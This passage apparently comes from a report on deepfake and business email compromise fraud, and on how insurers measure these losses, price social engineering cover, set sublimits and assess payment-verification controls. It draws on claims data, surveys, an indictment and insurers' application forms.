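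Insurers' averages change as late costs arrive. Claims Journal (2025) reported Coalition's average BEC loss for 2024 as $35,000, but the 28% fall announced a year later implies a 2024 average of about $37,500. The 2025 average may rise in the same way. National figures also vary much more than global ones. Canadian Underwriter reports that Coalition's BEC claims in Canada rose by 171% in 2025 and its funds transfer claims by 57%, while the average loss from each fell. Canada has far fewer policyholders than the United States, so a modest number of extra claims can produce a large percentage increase.

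Severity figures can also understate the largest frauds. If an insurer measures severity by what each claim costs it, a loss far above the sublimit counts toward the average only up to the sublimit.

Recoveries also make the averages harder to interpret. In 2024, about a quarter of Coalition's funds transfer claims ended with at least a partial recovery, according to Claims Journal. The 2025 figures look similar: Coalition recovered $21.8 million from about 108 incidents, compared with perhaps 410 funds transfer claims. So about three in four companies got nothing back this way and depended on their insurance.

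### Surveys of security leaders

Surveys produce the most alarming numbers. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders in North America, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region between March and May 2025. Of these, 62% said their organisation had experienced a deepfake attack in the previous 12 months. A separate Gartner interview puts the share that encountered a deepfake at 43% for audio calls and 37% for video calls.

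Gartner repeated the questions in 2026 with 297 security leaders. Ucar, in *Deepfake Statistics 2026*, reports results of 41% for audio calls and 35% for video calls. Both are two points lower than a year before, but with samples of about 300 that difference could easily be chance. The surveys therefore show no detectable growth in deepfake calls between 2025 and 2026, which is surprising given how much cheaper the tools became. Ucar claims in the headline that 62% of organisations report a deepfake incident "in 2026", but the figure comes from the 2025 survey. Ucar runs Keepnet, which sells training against this kind of attack.

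Gartner's 62% includes failed attempts, so a respondent could answer yes without having lost any money. It also includes attacks on automated processes, such as software that checks a customer's face or voice. Those attacks don't deceive an employee, so they have little to do with social engineering cover.

daily.dev, an aggregator that summarised The Register's coverage of the 2025 survey, reports that the attacks led to business disruption, financial loss or stolen intellectual property in only 6% of cases. If this means 6% of the organisations that met a deepfake call, it amounts to about eight of the 302. Some of those eight may have had their work disrupted and lost no money.

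That would largely explain the gap between the surveys and the claims data. In 2026, 41% of Gartner's survey respondents had encountered a deepfake on an audio call. In 2025, Coalition received funds transfer claims, whether or not they involved AI, on about 0.41% of its policies, a rate about a hundred times lower. Gartner's respondents probably also work for larger organisations than Coalition's policyholders, and larger organisations attract more attacks. Coalition found that businesses with more than $100 million in revenue filed claims five times as often as smaller ones.

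The surveys can also miss attacks. A security chief can only report the deepfakes that somebody recognised, and the most convincing ones may have passed as ordinary calls. In a big company, the security chief may not hear about a strange call to the accounts department, particularly if the employee hung up.

### The $129 million indictment

Criminal cases provide the best evidence on individual frauds. Prosecutors may have the suspects' messages, recordings and bank records, so they can say with some confidence that an impostor used AI. The November 2026 indictment in New York over fake chief executives and lawyers is by far the largest such case described here.

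Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) lists the six losses that the US Department of Justice announcement itemises:

| Victim | Alleged loss |
|---|---|
| Financial technology company, United Kingdom | $11,578,474 |
| Pet food company, Florida | $5,242,747 |
| Hospital system, Missouri | $4,829,580 |
| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4,639,918 |
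| Hospital system, California | $2,968,497 |
| Bank, Rhode Island | $2,684,580 |

These six losses add up to about $31.9 million, so the announcement gives no breakdown for three quarters of the alleged total. They average $5.3 million, more than twenty times a $250,000 sublimit. Prosecutors may have listed the largest losses, but if the others were of similar size, about two dozen companies paid, out of the thousands allegedly targeted. On those rough numbers, at most about one attempt in a hundred succeeded, which is another reason not to treat survey figures on attempts as figures on losses.

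The five American victims in the indictment allegedly lost about $20.4 million, two thirds of the $30.3 million in AI-tagged BEC losses that the FBI recorded for all of 2025. The alleged scheme ran from 2024 to 2026, so some of these payments may fall in other years, and some victims may have gone to an FBI field office, whose reports the centre doesn't necessarily count. Still, if one group could take $20 million from five American companies, and $129 million worldwide, $30 million looks much too low for all AI-enabled BEC in the United States in a year.

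The $129 million figure is still only an allegation. Bot Mutiny notes that the announcement omits which tools were used, how the imitation worked, and whether any of the money was recovered. It is also unclear whether every fraud involved a deepfake. One defendant allegedly played the British lawyers using a handwritten script, which a person could do in their own voice without AI.

### Why nobody can tell how much AI matters

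Someone who pays after a phone call from a cloned voice usually has no recording of the call. They remember that the caller sounded like their boss and later learn that it was someone else, but a talented mimic or a bad line would have left the same memory. Emails survive, but a polished email carries no reliable sign of who or what wrote it.

An insurer has little reason to find out whether a fraud involved AI. Under wording like ISO's, the insured company has to prove that an impostor gave the instruction, and the claim pays the same whether or not the impostor used AI. A forensic study of the call would cost money without changing the payment, so the insurer will often record the loss only as "impersonation of chief executive." This could change if crime insurers started to use AI exclusions or offered higher limits for deepfakes.

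Some frauds are missing from all of the counts. A company may not report a fraud because it wants to protect its reputation or doubts that the police can help. A company whose loss is smaller than its retention has little reason to claim, and companies without cover don't appear in the claims data.

Loss data can also overcount AI-enabled fraud, an error that gets less attention. An employee who sent $200,000 to a stranger would rather say that a convincing deepfake fooled them than admit they skipped the callback to verify the request. Managers have the same incentive when they explain the loss to shareholders. Without a recording, these accounts are hard to disprove.

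The FBI's data are consistent with losses from AI-enabled BEC in 2025 of anywhere from $30 million, the amount victims linked to AI, to $3.05 billion, the total for all reported BEC. The upper figure is possible because criminals could in principle have used AI in every case. Narrowing this range may be less useful than it sounds, because a loss can be AI-enabled even if AI didn't add to it, as when criminals use a chatbot to write an email they would otherwise have written themselves.

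A better approach is to check whether total fraud is growing faster than before, which doesn't require identifying AI in each case. The FBI reported BEC losses of about $2.9 billion in 2023 and $2.8 billion in 2024, so the 2025 figure is only about 3% higher than the 2023 figure, while total reported losses rose by 67% over the same two years. Coalition's funds transfer claims show a similar pattern.

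The flat total could hide a real increase in the threat if companies were improving their defences at the same time. For example, if more of them had started calling back to check payment requests, BEC might have fallen sharply without AI. The data can't rule this out, but they make it hard to argue that AI had already caused a surge in stolen company payments by the end of 2025. The increase in BEC claims since then is the first sign in Coalition's figures that this might be changing, and it involves hijacked inboxes more than deepfake calls.

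### The $40 billion forecast

The $40 billion figure that articles about deepfakes often quote is a forecast. In 2024, the Deloitte Center for Financial Services predicted that generative AI could help push fraud losses in the United States from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027.

Deloitte's $40 billion figure for 2027 is a projection of fraud in general, with AI as a reason to expect fast growth. Deloitte drew on the FBI's complaint data, and its starting figure is very close to the FBI's $12.5 billion total for all reported internet crime in 2023, including romance scams and fake online shops. Deloitte then assumed growth of 32% a year, which actually gives about $37 billion in 2027. Articles that present the $40 billion as an estimate of what criminals will steal with deepfakes are wrong.

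The forecast that losses will reach $40 billion by 2027 has so far been close on the total. Growth of 32% a year would have produced losses of $21.4 billion in 2025, and the FBI recorded $20.9 billion. Losses would now have to grow by about 38% a year to reach $40 billion by 2027. At the 26% growth of 2025, they would reach about $33 billion. But the FBI linked only 4% of the 2025 losses to AI, and $7.2 billion of them came from cryptocurrency investment scams, which it attributes largely to criminal groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. The total could therefore reach $40 billion even if deepfakes added little, or fall short even if deepfake fraud against companies grew quickly.

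## How insurers set prices and limits for the risk

An insurer that sells social engineering cover has to set its price about a year ahead, without knowing how much AI will add to fraud in that time. It needs to estimate how many claims it will pay and how large they will be, but it doesn't need to know which frauds will involve AI.

### How insurers build a premium

Insurers start with the expected claims cost, which is the expected number of claims per policy in a year multiplied by the expected payment per claim. They then add their expenses, such as the broker's commission and the cost of handling claims, along with a profit margin and a charge in case their estimates are wrong.

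Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a company has a 0.5% chance each year of losing money to an impostor. If that happens, it loses $50,000 in 70% of cases, $300,000 in 25% and $5 million in 5%. The average loss is

0.70 × $50,000 + 0.25 × $300,000 + 0.05 × $5,000,000 = $360,000.

Multiplying the average loss of $360,000 by 0.5% gives an expected cost of $1,800 a year. The $5 million fraud is one loss in twenty, but it contributes $250,000 of that average.

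With a $250,000 sublimit, and ignoring the retention, the insurer pays $50,000 on the smallest loss and $250,000 on either of the others. Its average payment falls to $110,000 and its expected yearly cost to $550, so the insured company bears the other $1,250 of expected yearly loss. The table shows what happens if fraud gets worse.

| Change | Expected yearly cost of fraud | Insurer's share | Company's share |
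|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,800 | $550 | $1,250 |
| Frauds become twice as frequent | $3,600 | $1,100 | $2,500 |
| Every loss doubles in size | $3,600 | $725 | $2,875 |
| Both | $7,200 | $1,450 | $5,750 |

Doubling the frequency of losses doubles the insurer's cost, but doubling the size of every loss raises it by less than a third. The two larger losses had already reached the cap, so only the $50,000 loss can increase what the insurer pays. The insured company bears $1,625 of the extra $1,800 that larger losses cost. An insurer with a low sublimit is therefore more exposed to AI that lets criminals attempt many more frauds than to AI that helps them steal more each time.

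The invented figures are in a realistic range. Coalition's 2025 claim rate and average loss for funds transfer fraud imply a cost of roughly $580 per policyholder.

The charge for uncertainty is harder to illustrate, because it depends on how cautious the insurer is. If the insurer thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will double the frequency of fraud next year, its expected cost rises from $550 to $660. It will probably want to charge more than the extra $110, because frequency would double for all its customers in the same year, so good years for some couldn't offset bad years for others. Thiel lists quantifying deepfake exposure among the work actuaries could still do, which suggests that insurers' estimates are rough.

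ISO, which publishes the model forms, also supplies American crime insurers with advisory loss costs, which are estimates of expected claims cost that they may use in their own rates. Verisk included new ones in its 2022 revision of the crime programme. An insurer that uses them multiplies the loss cost by its own factor to cover expenses and profit. FMIC's *Crime Coverage* (2020), a manual page from the Michigan insurer Frankenmuth, lists a factor of 3.00, so about a third of the price pays for expected claims. At that factor, a $550 loss cost becomes a $1,650 premium.

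A factor of 3 looks high, but crime premiums are often small, so an insurer's fixed costs take up a large part of them. Frankenmuth's minimum premium for a crime policy was $100. Its manual page lists eight insuring agreements, from employee theft to counterfeit money, but none for impersonation, so the $1,650 only illustrates the method.

### Limits on sale in 2025 and 2026

The most common cap on social engineering losses in the United States is $250,000. *Cyber or Crime Policy*, a guide from the wholesale broker CRC Group, gives that as the standard limit in most crime policies and the maximum in many cyber policies. It describes the cover in cyber policies as often a "throw in". *Fidelity and crime* (Nitowski, 2026), a market forecast from the broker WTW, puts the limit in American crime policies at $250,000 to $1 million.

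Small businesses often get lower limits for social engineering. Through its online platform, the broker Acrisure offers them cyber cover with an overall limit of up to $2 million, of which no more than $100,000 is for social engineering. Larger buyers can get more, especially when they buy as a group. Keenan's *2025-26 SAFER Cyber Program Update* describes a scheme for California schools and colleges in which each member has a $4 million limit and a $500,000 sublimit for social engineering. Low sublimits can be a particular problem for professional firms, which may move large sums for clients while paying a modest premium. Snape (2026), in *AI sharpens attacks on law firms*, reports that specialists at the underwriting firm Amwins named small sublimits as a key issue for law firms.

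As companies get larger, their payments grow much faster than these limits. A multinational may send single payments a thousand times larger than a small shop's, but going by these figures, its social engineering limit might be only ten times higher. A $250,000 cap gives nearly complete cover to a company that never pays a supplier more than $40,000, but very little to one that routinely wires $3 million.

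Insurers sometimes raise their standard limits. Coalition doubled its standard cybercrime limit in Australia to A$500,000, and its underwriters can approve up to A$1 million, according to *Coalition doubles standard cybercrime limit*, an Australian trade report. The average funds transfer loss among Coalition's customers was then about A$278,000, more than the old limit of A$250,000.

### The price of a higher limit

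In the example above, raising the sublimit from $250,000 to $1 million quadruples the limit but increases the insurer's expected cost by only about 45%, from $550 to $800. Only the $5 million fraud, which accounts for one loss in twenty, uses much of the extra cover. A company that makes large payments might reasonably expect its broker to find the extra limit at a modest price.

Public prices are rare. The clearest are in Miller's *Social engineering facility*, a 2024 bulletin from a London broker advertising separate fraud cover for companies whose cyber policies left a gap. The minimum premium was $15,000 for a $500,000 limit and $20,000 for $1 million, and limits went up to $3 million.

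The first price is 3% of the limit. If one customer in 33 had a fraud of $500,000 or more in a year, those claims alone would use up all the premiums. In the illustration, the same limit has an expected cost of $675, or a price of about $2,000 using Frankenmuth's factor. Miller's price is more than seven times that. Part of the difference may be that these are minimum premiums, set for companies that handle a lot of money. A finance director who knows the company's payment controls are weak also has more reason to pay $15,000 for extra cover. An insurer that can't identify these buyers has to charge everyone more to cover their losses.

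The second $500,000 of coverage costs only $5,000 more, in line with the arithmetic. That is a third of the price of the first $500,000, compared with less than a fifth in the illustration. Miller's underwriters may have expected more very large frauds than the illustration assumes, or charged extra because large frauds are harder to predict, but two minimum prices aren't enough to tell which.

A company can also buy excess cover above its crime policy. Intact Insurance (2025) sells this in Canada above the first $250,000 of social engineering cover, normally with a limit that matches the underlying limit, up to $1 million. It requires a callback procedure and staff training before it will quote. Intact can also write the excess policy to pay as though the first policy had no callback condition, which may be worth more to some buyers than the extra limit. Nitowski reports that a growing number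 of American clients want such policies and that insurers sell them at competitive rates, but gives no prices.

At the other end of the market, Barton-upon-Humber Town Council in England paid £177 plus tax for a one-year cyber policy with a £250,000 limit, starting in June 2025 (Coalition, 2025). The premium covers data breaches and ransomware as well as any cover for stolen funds. Coalition's average policyholder costs it about $580 in transfer fraud alone, so it evidently expects a small council to lose much less than the average customer.

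### Rates for crime and cyber insurance

Crime insurance rates, the prices for a given amount of cover, have stayed flat in the United States while voice-cloning and video tools have become cheaper and better. WTW's *Insurance Marketplace Realities 2026* (2025) predicted no change in rates for primary or excess crime policies, because the business was profitable and insurers wanted more of it. Nitowski repeated the forecast in February 2026 but warned that insurers would start to reassess prices, limits and deductibles for individual accounts as recent losses worked through the claims process.

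Cyber insurance rates fell 7% worldwide and 3% in the United States in the last quarter of 2025, according to an index from the broker Marsh (*Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 4 Percent in Q4 2025*, 2026). Carrier Management (2026) notes that the index leans towards larger customers, so rates for small businesses may have moved differently. A Marsh broker, who called the British market "a bit of a bloodbath", told S&P Global that by early 2026 American cyber prices were close to flat, but British prices were still falling by 7% on average and by 19% for companies with revenues of £1 billion to £5 billion.

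The fall is part of a wider decline in commercial insurance prices. Marsh's index for all commercial insurance dropped 6% in the second quarter of 2026, its eighth quarterly fall in a row, according to *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Extend Decline in Q2 2026* (2026). Insurers had plenty of capital and were competing for customers.

Flat rates do not prove that insurers think deepfakes are harmless. A crime premium also covers theft by employees, and most of a cyber premium covers other risks, such as ransomware, so the price of social engineering cover could rise without changing the total much. But flat rates are consistent with American loss data, which showed no surge in stolen company payments by the end of 2025.

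Canada may be different. Intact Insurance reports that its social engineering claims became 75% more frequent in 2024 and that the average claim rose by 115%. Together, these increases would nearly quadruple the cost of fraud per policy in one year. The figures come from a leaflet advertising extra fraud cover, and it doesn't give the number of claims, so a few large losses could explain much of the rise in the average claim. The figures still show why an insurer would want to keep its sublimit. With that cap, it would pay for nearly all of the increase in frequency but much less of the increase in claim size.

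If AI increases losses, crime insurers should notice fairly soon. Nitowski says that theft by insiders can take more than seven times as long to discover as theft by outsiders. A company that pays someone impersonating a supplier often finds out when the real supplier asks for its money, so the claim can arrive in time to affect the next renewal.

### Whether insurers charge separately for AI

None of the manuals, application forms and market reports above contains a separate charge for deepfakes. Insurers respond to AI-enabled fraud mainly through the limit, the retention and the conditions of cover. When they change the general rate, the change applies to all causes of loss.

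Insurers can adjust prices for callbacks more easily than for deepfakes, because a customer either makes callbacks or doesn't. AmTrust Financial's *Crime Insurance Supplemental Application* (2020), which uses the wording of ISO's original impersonation endorsement, asks the applicant to choose one of that endorsement's options for verifying transfers. The question appears under "Rating Information", separately from the underwriting questions, so the answer presumably affects the price. The form doesn't give the size of any discount. It also has no question about deepfakes, which is unsurprising because ISO's wording dates from 2015.

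An insurer that uses ISO's 2021 form, which makes verification compulsory, has no unverified option to sell at a higher price.

Some insurers adjust the limit instead. The League of Minnesota Cities runs an insurance pool for the state's cities. For cover renewing from January 2026, its *2025-2026 coverage changes* sets a standard limit of $50,000 for fraudulent instructions, which rises to $250,000 if the city verified the request with a known contact or a number already on file. In the illustration, the lower limit would cost the pool $250 a year per member and the higher one $550 at the same rate of fraud. If callbacks prevented more than about 55% of the frauds, the pool would spend less with the higher limit, even though it would pay five times as much on a large claim.

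The offer may be less generous than it looks. The League's summary doesn't make clear whether the city must have made a callback on the fraudulent payment itself or only have a callback procedure. If the callback on that payment is required, the higher limit covers only frauds that a genuine callback failed to catch, which should be rare. If having a procedure is enough, the pool will pay the higher limit more often. A city should ask which reading applies.

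AIG's *Crime and Fidelity Claims Intelligence Series Report* also suggests that companies able to show good practices, such as requiring several people to approve a transfer, may get social engineering cover on better terms, but it does not specify a discount. Nitowski likewise expects tighter terms for companies with weak verification and broader terms for companies that can prove their controls work.

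Insurers have a practical reason not to price AI separately. To set a surcharge for deepfakes, an actuary would need to know how much they increase the frequency or size of losses from impersonation fraud, and claims files rarely contain that information. For example, an insurer could charge more to companies whose executives have hours of video online, but it would be guessing at the effect on losses.

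Underwriters may already be charging for deepfake risk without it appearing in a rate filing or manual. Surplus lines insurers generally don't file their rates with state regulators, and underwriters at licensed insurers can often adjust the filed rate to reflect a customer's management and controls.

The most quoted evidence that insurers have ignored AI-enabled fraud is a review of 76 public filings by 49 insurers and reinsurers (companies that insure insurers), announced in *New Research Examines Insurance's Verification Gap Amid Rapid AI Adoption* (Lemoine, 2026). Researchers at the consultancy Alchemy Crew Ventures searched the filings for a dozen terms related to AI-made evidence and media. Six of the 49 companies mentioned deepfakes, always as a cybersecurity concern, and none mentioned voice cloning. The sample included five of the world's ten largest reinsurers, none of which mentioned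 deepfakes.

Clearspeed, which sells technology that assesses risk from people's voices, commissioned the study and would benefit if insurers thought they had neglected the problem. The study is also mainly about a different fraud, in which customers send their own insurer fake photographs or documents to support a claim.

The bigger problem with using the study as evidence about prices is that the researchers searched annual reports, shareholder documents and statutory returns, which describe a whole company's finances. An insurer could have a detailed charge for voice cloning in its crime rate manual and never mention it in those documents. Annual reports concentrate on risks large enough to affect investors, and deepfake fraud may not be one of them, since most claims are capped at $250,000. Hinton (2026), in *Insurers Filed Deepfakes Under Cybersecurity. The Risk Walked Into The Claims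 File*, reads the results as a sign that insurers' public warnings about deepfakes haven't reached the documents in which they set reserves. That is fair up to a point, but annual reports mostly give total reserves for broad classes of business, so the absence of one type of fraud is weak evidence that an insurer has failed to allow for it.

### Whether one campaign could hit many policyholders at once

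Accumulation is the risk that a single cause produces claims from many policyholders at once. Insurers fear it because their business depends on only a few customers having large losses in any one year.

An insurer with 10,000 policies like the one in the illustration, each with a 0.5% chance of loss, expects 50 claims costing about $5.5 million. If the frauds are independent of each other, the number of claims will fall between roughly 36 and 64 in nineteen years out of twenty. But if a new tool makes fraud twice as common everywhere, the insurer will get about 100 claims and pay $11 million. It has collected $16.5 million at $1,650 a policy, so it can pay the claims, but it will probably lose money after expenses.

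If ransomware spread through software used by a tenth of an insurer's 10,000 customers, and each of those 1,000 companies claimed a $1 million limit, the insurer would owe $1 billion within days. Fraud losses can't easily build up this way, because thieves deceive companies one at a time and need bank accounts to receive the money. The sublimit also caps each fraud claim at $250,000.

Law360's *AI Executive Scam Case Highlights Cyber Coverage Limits* uses the $129 million indictment to illustrate how little coverage companies have for social engineering losses. The itemised losses suggest there were about two dozen victims. If one insurer had covered all of them, each with a $250,000 sublimit, it would have owed about $6 million, and the victims would have borne the other 95%. The claims would have hurt the insurer but been far from catastrophic.

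Fraud could still accumulate through a shared supplier. A thief who controls the mailbox of a supplier with hundreds of customers can send all of them new bank details in an afternoon. If 40 of those customers had the same insurer and each lost at least $250,000, the insurer would owe $10 million, almost twice its expected claims for the year. A callback to the supplier's real number would stop most of these payments, so the insurer has a reason to require callbacks from every policyholder. Payment processors raise a similar concern, and Nitowski expects underwriters to scrutinize the outside firms that handle companies' payments more closely.

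AI could also remove some of the labour that keeps frauds separate. If software could research targets, call them and answer their questions without a person involved, one criminal group could run thousands of frauds at once. The security company Sophos found no fully autonomous AI attacks and only one confirmed deepfake in 661 cases from 2025, according to Hinton. But those cases come from one firm in one year, and an insurer pricing cover for 2027 has to allow for criminals having better tools.

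One fraud can also lead to claims on several of a company's policies, and Nitowski says the overlap between crime and cyber cover is a focus for underwriters in 2026. CyberCube, a firm that models cyber losses for insurers, has mapped six categories of AI-related loss across eleven types of policy. Hinton notes that CyberCube declined to say which of those policies would pay.

Insurers can limit accumulation by capping what they pay for one event across a group of policyholders. The Californian schools' scheme caps payments at $5 million for a single event, in addition to each member's own limit. If one fraudster deceived ten districts and each claimed its full $500,000, their claims would reach that cap. An eleventh district might then get less than its own policy promised, or the members might have to share the money.

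## What underwriters require, and whether the controls work

An underwriter decides whether to sell fraud cover, and on what terms, largely from a form the company fills in about itself. After a fraud, the insurer can compare the company's answers with what the employee did.

### What the application forms ask

Forms from eight insurers, five of them American, show the usual questions. These forms aren't a random sample, and some insurers put their fraud questions in a separate supplement, so a question missing from the main form may appear there.

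On the strictest forms, insurers ask about callbacks and specify which number to call. In an American cyber application, Tokio Marine HCC (2026) asks whether the company confirms new payment instructions and changed account details by a direct call, "using only the telephone number provided" before the request arrived. Intact Insurance's *Social Engineering Supplemental Application* (2023), a Canadian form, has much the same question. AmTrust Financial also asks whether someone other than the employee who received the request makes the call, and whether a supervisor approves the change.

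Hamilton's *Commercial Crime Application* (2026), an American form, refers to a written procedure that requires employees only to "attempt to verify" a supplier's new bank details by calling a number on file. The chief executive of SJ Computers made such a call, left a voicemail, and paid the thief when nobody called back.

Other insurers accept any second channel. Coalition (2023), in an American application it may since have replaced, asks whether the company uses "a secondary means of communication" to validate transfers above $5,000, transfers above $25,000 and any change of bank details. Beazley's *Cyber Insurance Application*, for smaller companies in Britain and elsewhere outside the United States, asks whether the company confirms a supplier's new details by a different method from the one used to make the request. At-Bay's *Cyber Insurance Application* (2026), for American companies,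 asks whether two employees authorise and verify every transfer above $25,000, but does not ask about callbacks.

Chubb's *Cyber Enterprise Risk Management* (2022), a long Irish proposal form, has no question about payment checks. This is weak evidence of how Chubb underwrites fraud, because the company introduced a separate supplement with its American social engineering cover in 2014. Travelers also has separate supplements, according to its *Crime Non-Financial Applications and Forms*.

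Most of the forms also ask about multi-factor login, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

| Insurer, market and cover | Call to a number on file | Second person involved | Multi-factor login | Staff training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokio Marine HCC, US, cyber | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with simulated phishing |
| AmTrust Financial, US, crime | Yes | Yes | Not asked | Not asked |
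| Hamilton, US, crime | An attempt | Yes, two approvers | Yes | Yes |
| At-Bay, US, cyber | Not asked | Yes, above $25,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Coalition, US, cyber | Any second channel | Not asked | Yes | Not asked |
| Beazley, UK and elsewhere, cyber | Any second channel | Not asked | Yes | Yes |
| Intact Insurance, Canada, crime | Yes | Yes | Not asked | Yes |
| Chubb, Ireland, cyber | Not asked | Not asked | Yes | Yes |

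None of the eight forms has a question about deepfakes or cloned voices. Intact comes closest by asking whether staff training covers impersonation. Kennedys predicted in February 2026 that underwriters might look more to protocols for verifying executives' identity and to deepfake detection tools, but At-Bay's June 2026 form mentions neither. In an interview for Lowenstein Sandler's *AI Is Changing Cyber Risk*, David Anderson says underwriters are moving from tick-box questionnaires to controls that companies have tested, and that companies able to show them can get wider cover and higher limits. Underwriters may well ask large customers such questions in meetings, so the questions wouldn't appear on a public form.

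The lack of a question about deepfakes is probably not a serious fault, since a good payment check works however well the thief imitates somebody. A bigger gap is that several of the callback questions cover only outsiders. Tokio Marine HCC asks about vendors, clients and customers, and Hamilton and Beazley ask about suppliers. A company could truthfully answer yes to all three and still have no rule for checking an order from its own chief executive, which is what the thieves faked in the $190,000 Teams claim. Intact does ask about requests from inside the organisation, and about any procedure beyond having two people authorise the payment.

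### Questions, conditions and advice

The same callback can affect the price of a policy, decide a claim, or be no more than a suggestion.

Some answers change the price or terms. When Chubb launched its social engineering cover, its underwriters used the supplement to "underwrite and price coverage", according to IA Magazine's *Chubb's New Crime Coverage Offers Protection From Impostors*. Insurers can also reward controls after a loss. Insurance Journal reported that in 2019 Coalition offered to halve the deductible, by up to $10,000, for customers who required multi-factor login on business email but still had a loss through a compromised mailbox.

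A verification condition concerns what an employee did about one payment, so a company can answer every question honestly and still lose its claim if somebody skipped the call to verify it.

An advice sheet from Intact Insurance (2025) recommends calling a predetermined number, turning on multi-factor login for cloud email and having several people review each wire transfer. A company can ignore this advice and keep its cover, unless its policy or application contains the same step. Intact's own fraud forms, for example, include the callback. National Law Review suggests that companies document callbacks even when the policy doesn't require them, so that the insurer can't argue that the loss was avoidable.

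### When an answer turns out to be wrong

The best-known dispute over a wrong answer on an insurance application involved ransomware, not payment fraud. International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Decatur, Illinois, had a $1 million cyber policy from Travelers. Its chief executive had signed a "Multi-Factor Authentication Attestation" as part of the application (JD Supra, 2022). In May 2022 ransomware hit the company, apparently for the second time in two years (Reed Smith, 2022). Travelers investigated and alleged that ICS used multi-factor authentication only for its firewall, not for its server or anything else (Insurance Journal, 2022).

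Travelers refused the claim and sued on 6 July 2022 to rescind the policy, which would cancel it as though it had never existed. On 26 August ICS agreed to a judgment rescinding it, according to Lockton's *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully to cyber insurance application*. The agreement left ICS with no cover for "past, present, and future claims" (Insurance Journal, 2022).

The case settled very little law, though lawyers and brokers often cite it as a warning. No judge decided whether the attestation was false or whether the chief executive understood what it covered. The case does show how weak a policyholder's position can be. Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims* explains that in Illinois an insurer can rescind if the applicant meant to deceive it or if the misstatement materially affected the risk. An honest mistake can therefore be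 grounds for rescission.

In September 2025, an Illinois federal court held in *Call One v. Berkley* that Berkley could rescind a telecommunications company's policy because the company had not reported a tax audit when it renewed, and the omission was material (Simpson Thacher's *Insurer Entitled To Rescission Of Policy Based On Material Misrepresentations* (2025)). The case did not involve cybersecurity, but the same argument would apply to a false answer about callbacks.

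Other American states protect policyholders more. Miller Nash's *When the Application Is the Risk of Rescission* notes that some require the insurer to prove intent to deceive, sometimes by "clear and convincing evidence", which is hard to do. Some also make the insurer refund premiums before seeking rescission.

An insurer has little reason to check the answers closely until it receives a large claim. Policyholders' lawyers call checking them only then "post-loss underwriting". Inside Privacy's *Cyber Insurer Seeks to Void Data Breach Coverage Because of Purported Misstatements* uses the term for an earlier lawsuit, in which Columbia Casualty argued that even a negligent misstatement by Cottage Health, a hospital group, voided the policy. The worry is that an insurer can collect premiums for years and then void the policy over an innocent error that had nothing to do with the loss.

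Insurers can check some answers in advance. Applicants to Tokio Marine HCC consent to scans of their internet-facing systems, which can reveal an exposed login page. But a scan can't show whether an accounts clerk phones suppliers to verify payment details, so for payment controls the insurer mostly has to take the company's word until there is a claim.

Suppose a company tells its insurer that it calls back every supplier who changes bank details. If it has never done so, the answer was false, and the insurer may be able to rescind the whole policy, including the ransomware cover. If the company normally makes the calls but an employee skips one in a busy week, the answer was true, and the insurer could deny the claim only under a verification condition. Cases between these two are harder to judge. Intact asks whether companies follow their procedures "without exception", so a finance director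 who answers yes is vouching for every clerk in every office. Tokio Marine HCC goes further on multi-factor login, because a company that answers yes also promises to keep it in force for the whole policy period.

Insurers also reserve different remedies for misstatements. At-Bay's form makes "any misrepresentation" grounds for rescinding the policy, though state law may narrow that. Coalition's older form also reserves a right to rescind, but the first remedy it lists is refusing claims related to the misstatement. If Coalition refused only those claims, a company that gave a wrong answer about callbacks would lose its fraud claim but keep its ransomware cover.

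British law makes the remedy more proportionate. Beazley's form refers to the Insurance Act 2015, under which a business must make a "fair presentation of the risk". If the business fails to do so, but not deliberately or recklessly, an insurer that would have charged more had it known can reduce the payout in proportion. If it charged £1,000 but would have charged £1,500, it can pay two thirds of the claim, or £100,000 on a claim of £150,000. But if the insurer would have insisted on a callback condition, it can treat the policy as having contained one, so a company that forgot to mention its lack of callbacks could lose the whole claim.

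### Callbacks, approvers and logins against a deepfake

A callback fails, with or without AI, if the fraudsters supplied the phone number. Apache's employee called the number on the thieves' letterhead, and Travelers' *Social Engineering Fraud Against Insurance Companies* warns that fraudsters change the phone number in an email signature so the call reaches them. Voice cloning makes this worse because the person who answers can sound like the supplier's real accounts manager.

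The Teams claim shows why "a secondary means of communication" is a poor test. If the employee checked with the fake law firm by phone or email after the video call, the company could arguably have answered yes to the question on Coalition's older form, even though the thieves controlled both channels. Beazley's question has the same weakness because it requires a different method but doesn't specify where the phone number should come from.

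Calling a number already on file exposes the fraud, because the call reaches the real person, who knows nothing about the payment. The thieves would also have to take over that person's phone line, which is much harder than copying a voice, or get the number on file changed first. For example, a criminal posing as a supplier might report a new phone number in March and a new bank account in April, so that the clerk's callback goes to the criminal. This is presumably why Tokio Marine HCC, AmTrust and Intact ask about checks on changed contact details as well as changed accounts.

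The method helps little with a new payee, such as the Mississippi law firm's fake client. AmTrust asks whether a company phones the receiving bank before adding a vendor's account to its payment system. That call checks the account rather than the person, and only works if the bank is willing to answer.

A second approver helps only if they check something the thief doesn't control. Medidata had three people involved in its payment, and all of them received the president's fake email and obeyed it. A deepfake call makes this easier to repeat, because the thieves can invite the approver to the same meeting. An approver who has watched the same video adds very little protection unless they also call the executive on a known number. Dollar thresholds create another gap, because thieves who learn that a company requires two approvals above $25,000 could split $190,000 into eight payments of $23,750.

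Multi-factor login makes it harder to break into a mailbox and send orders from a real account, as the thieves did to the Illinois receiver, but it does nothing when a real employee logs in and pays willingly. Deepfakes can also defeat the weaker kinds of multi-factor login. *Deepfakes Are Making Cyber Scams More Difficult to Detect* (Ojha, 2025) describes a 2023 attack on a software company in which an employee entered a password on a fake page, and a caller with the cloned voice of an IT colleague then asked for the login code. The attack compromised 27 of the company's customers. Ojha, who writes for Coalition, recommends login methods tied to the user's own device by a fingerprint or a hardware key, because the employee then has no code to read out.

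### Whether people can recognise a fake

Insurers often recommend looking for signs of a deepfake. Ojha suggests checking whether the person on screen blinks too much or not at all, whether their lips move naturally, and whether shadows fall where they should. Experiments suggest that most people are bad at spotting deepfakes.

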